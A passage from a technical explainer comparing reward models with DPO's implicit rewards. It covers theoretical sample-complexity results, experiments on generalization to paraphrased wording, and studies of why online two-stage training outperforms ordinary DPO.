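| Reward model, at most k nonzero weights | k log d/n | 0.000007 |
| Reward model, penalty on absolute weights | √(k log d/n) | 0.0026 |
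| DPO, maximum likelihood | d/n | 0.0001 |

Shi and colleagues also prove that every estimator of the policy weights has a worst-case error of at least order d/n once n is at least of order d² log d.

The theorem covers a narrow setting in which both models receive the true second-token weights and estimate only the first-token weights, and the second token repeats the first in every compared response. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the same problem there.

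The proved advantage also depends on the estimator in the first row, which may have to search through all sets of k features. The penalty in the second row is practical to compute, but its bound is better than d/n only when n is below d²/(k log d), or about 14,500 in the illustration. The lower bound for DPO applies only with about 7 million comparisons or more. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator where the lower bound holds.

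The advantage does not come from having two stages either. With the second-token weights fixed, a policy with first-token weights θ has the same implicit reward as a linear reward with weights θ − ν. The two classes therefore match, and a reward model fitted by plain maximum likelihood has the same d/n error as DPO. DPO could also match the sparse reward model by favoring zeros in θ − ν instead of in θ. In this construction, ν depends only on the features, the reference policy and the second-token weights, all of which the developer knows. The lower bound rules out this approach because it allows any dense target, as if ν were unknown.

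Computing the soft value of every partial response would be very hard for a real language model, so sparsity is easier to use in a reward model. Whether rewards are sparse is an empirical question. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model on frozen features worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero. But their conclusion that the policy always has the more complex target is too strong. In the two-token example, if the reward weights were −1.43 on A and 2 on B, the policy would need no weight on A, so its weights would be sparser than the reward model's.

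Theorem 11 extends the result to the KL-regularized objective. In its lower bound for DPO, the vocabulary and the reference policy are chosen based on the estimated weights, so the bound describes a worst case rather than one fixed task.

Shi and colleagues then compared a linear head with DPO's implicit reward on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. The linear head did better than DPO's implicit reward as they reduced the data, both when the labels marked the better response and when they marked the safer one. This fits the theorem's prediction, but they didn't use a sparse estimator, so the experiment doesn't test the mechanism in the proof. The two last layers also have different features, which could produce the same result.

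### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to those features. Suppose the hidden states are fixed, and consider one gradient step on a comparison between y_w and y_l. The step changes the linear head's reward for any other response y′ to a prompt x′ by a positive multiple of

h(x′,y′)ᵀ[h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)].

The change in the reward model's score depends only on hidden states, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response should also rise if the network represents the two similarly. The corresponding formula for DPO's implicit reward compares every token of y′ with every token of y_w and y_l. Matching tokens have positive coefficients, but different tokens can have negative ones. Training on one way of agreeing with a statement can therefore lower the implicit reward of another.

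They tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, labeled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They then trained both kinds of reward model from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, updating all the weights.

| Accuracy | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 100% | 100% |
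| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy near 2% means the implicit reward was almost always higher for disagreement once the wording changed. With only eight training responses, exact wording was a perfect cue, so this is an extreme case.

A larger experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds. After training on UltraFeedback, the linear head was usually more accurate than the implicit reward on held-out responses and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On math and code, the implicit reward did as well or better. After training on math problems instead, the linear head again did better when the wording changed, but had no clear advantage on other subjects. If DPO just needed more data, the linear head should have had an advantage on new subjects too, so these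 results favor the explanation based on wording.

Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that an implicit reward ranks poorly because the same model must learn to generate good answers. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's probability of answering correctly rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). Correct answers that were extremely unlikely at the start can therefore remain so.

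The soft value helps to explain this. Suppose correct answers earn δ, others earn 0, and the reference policy would complete the text s correctly with probability p. Then

V(s) = β log(1 + p(e^(δ/β) − 1)).

With δ = 1, β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁹, V(s) is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the policy has almost nothing to encode until the response is nearly complete.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to rank valid routes above invalid ones. On test graphs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the linear head 98.0%. The model with the implicit reward never generated a valid route, even for the training graphs.

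### Why a reward model helped on the same backbone

Swamy and colleagues had proved that matching reward and policy classes give equal policies, so they investigated why two-stage training still did better in practice. They used Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same human comparisons, and the reward model added one linear layer.

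They also used DPO for the second stage, in place of PPO. For each prompt they sampled 25 summaries, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. This online version beat ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a DPO-trained policy without any new human labels.

They considered several explanations:

- **Fresh samples carry new information.** The labels on those samples came from a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so they added no information about people's preferences.
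- **DPO stays less close to the reference policy.** Both versions used the same form of regularization, and the gap remained.
- **More samples make optimization easier.** Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** They collected a narrower data set using only samples from the fine-tuned model. Online training from that model only matched ordinary DPO, but online training that started from the DPO policy still improved it.
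- **Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses.** The linear head already had an advantage on held-out comparisons from the original data, so unfamiliar responses can't be the whole explanation.

For the last of these, Swamy and colleagues also trained a reward equal to the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, without a reference policy. On held-out comparisons, it ranked between the linear head and DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many samples.

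The training settings complicate this comparison. The linear head used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while DPO used 3 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.05. Under the rule for Adam given earlier for log-linear models, DPO would have needed a rate 20 times the reward model's, but its rate was ten times lower. That rule doesn't carry over directly to a full network, and low rates worked much better for DPO in these experiments. A second pass over the data also didn't close the gap between ordinary and online DPO. Still, some of the difference on held-out comparisons could come from how far each model had trained.

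They favor the explanation described earlier, that training finds simple rewards and the second stage then finds the more complex policies that are optimal for those rewards. They tested it by removing the difference in complexity between rewards and policies. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a human-written summary. A model that knew this reward would have to know the human summaries, so writing a high-scoring summary would be as easy as scoring one. Online training did not improve the score, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

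Both results fit the soft-value account, since short responses leave little future reward to encode. But the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against a simple version of that account, because the implicit reward ranked answers well on a task where generation is much harder than checking.

The two explanations disagree most clearly about single-token responses. Swamy and colleagues expect the reward and the policy to be equally hard to learn there, while Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden states, the linear head can still generalize to new tokens when the implicit reward cannot. The two-word experiment comes close to this case but doesn't settle the disagreement, because GPT-4o wrote and ranked the two-word summaries, which changed the source of the preferences along with the length.
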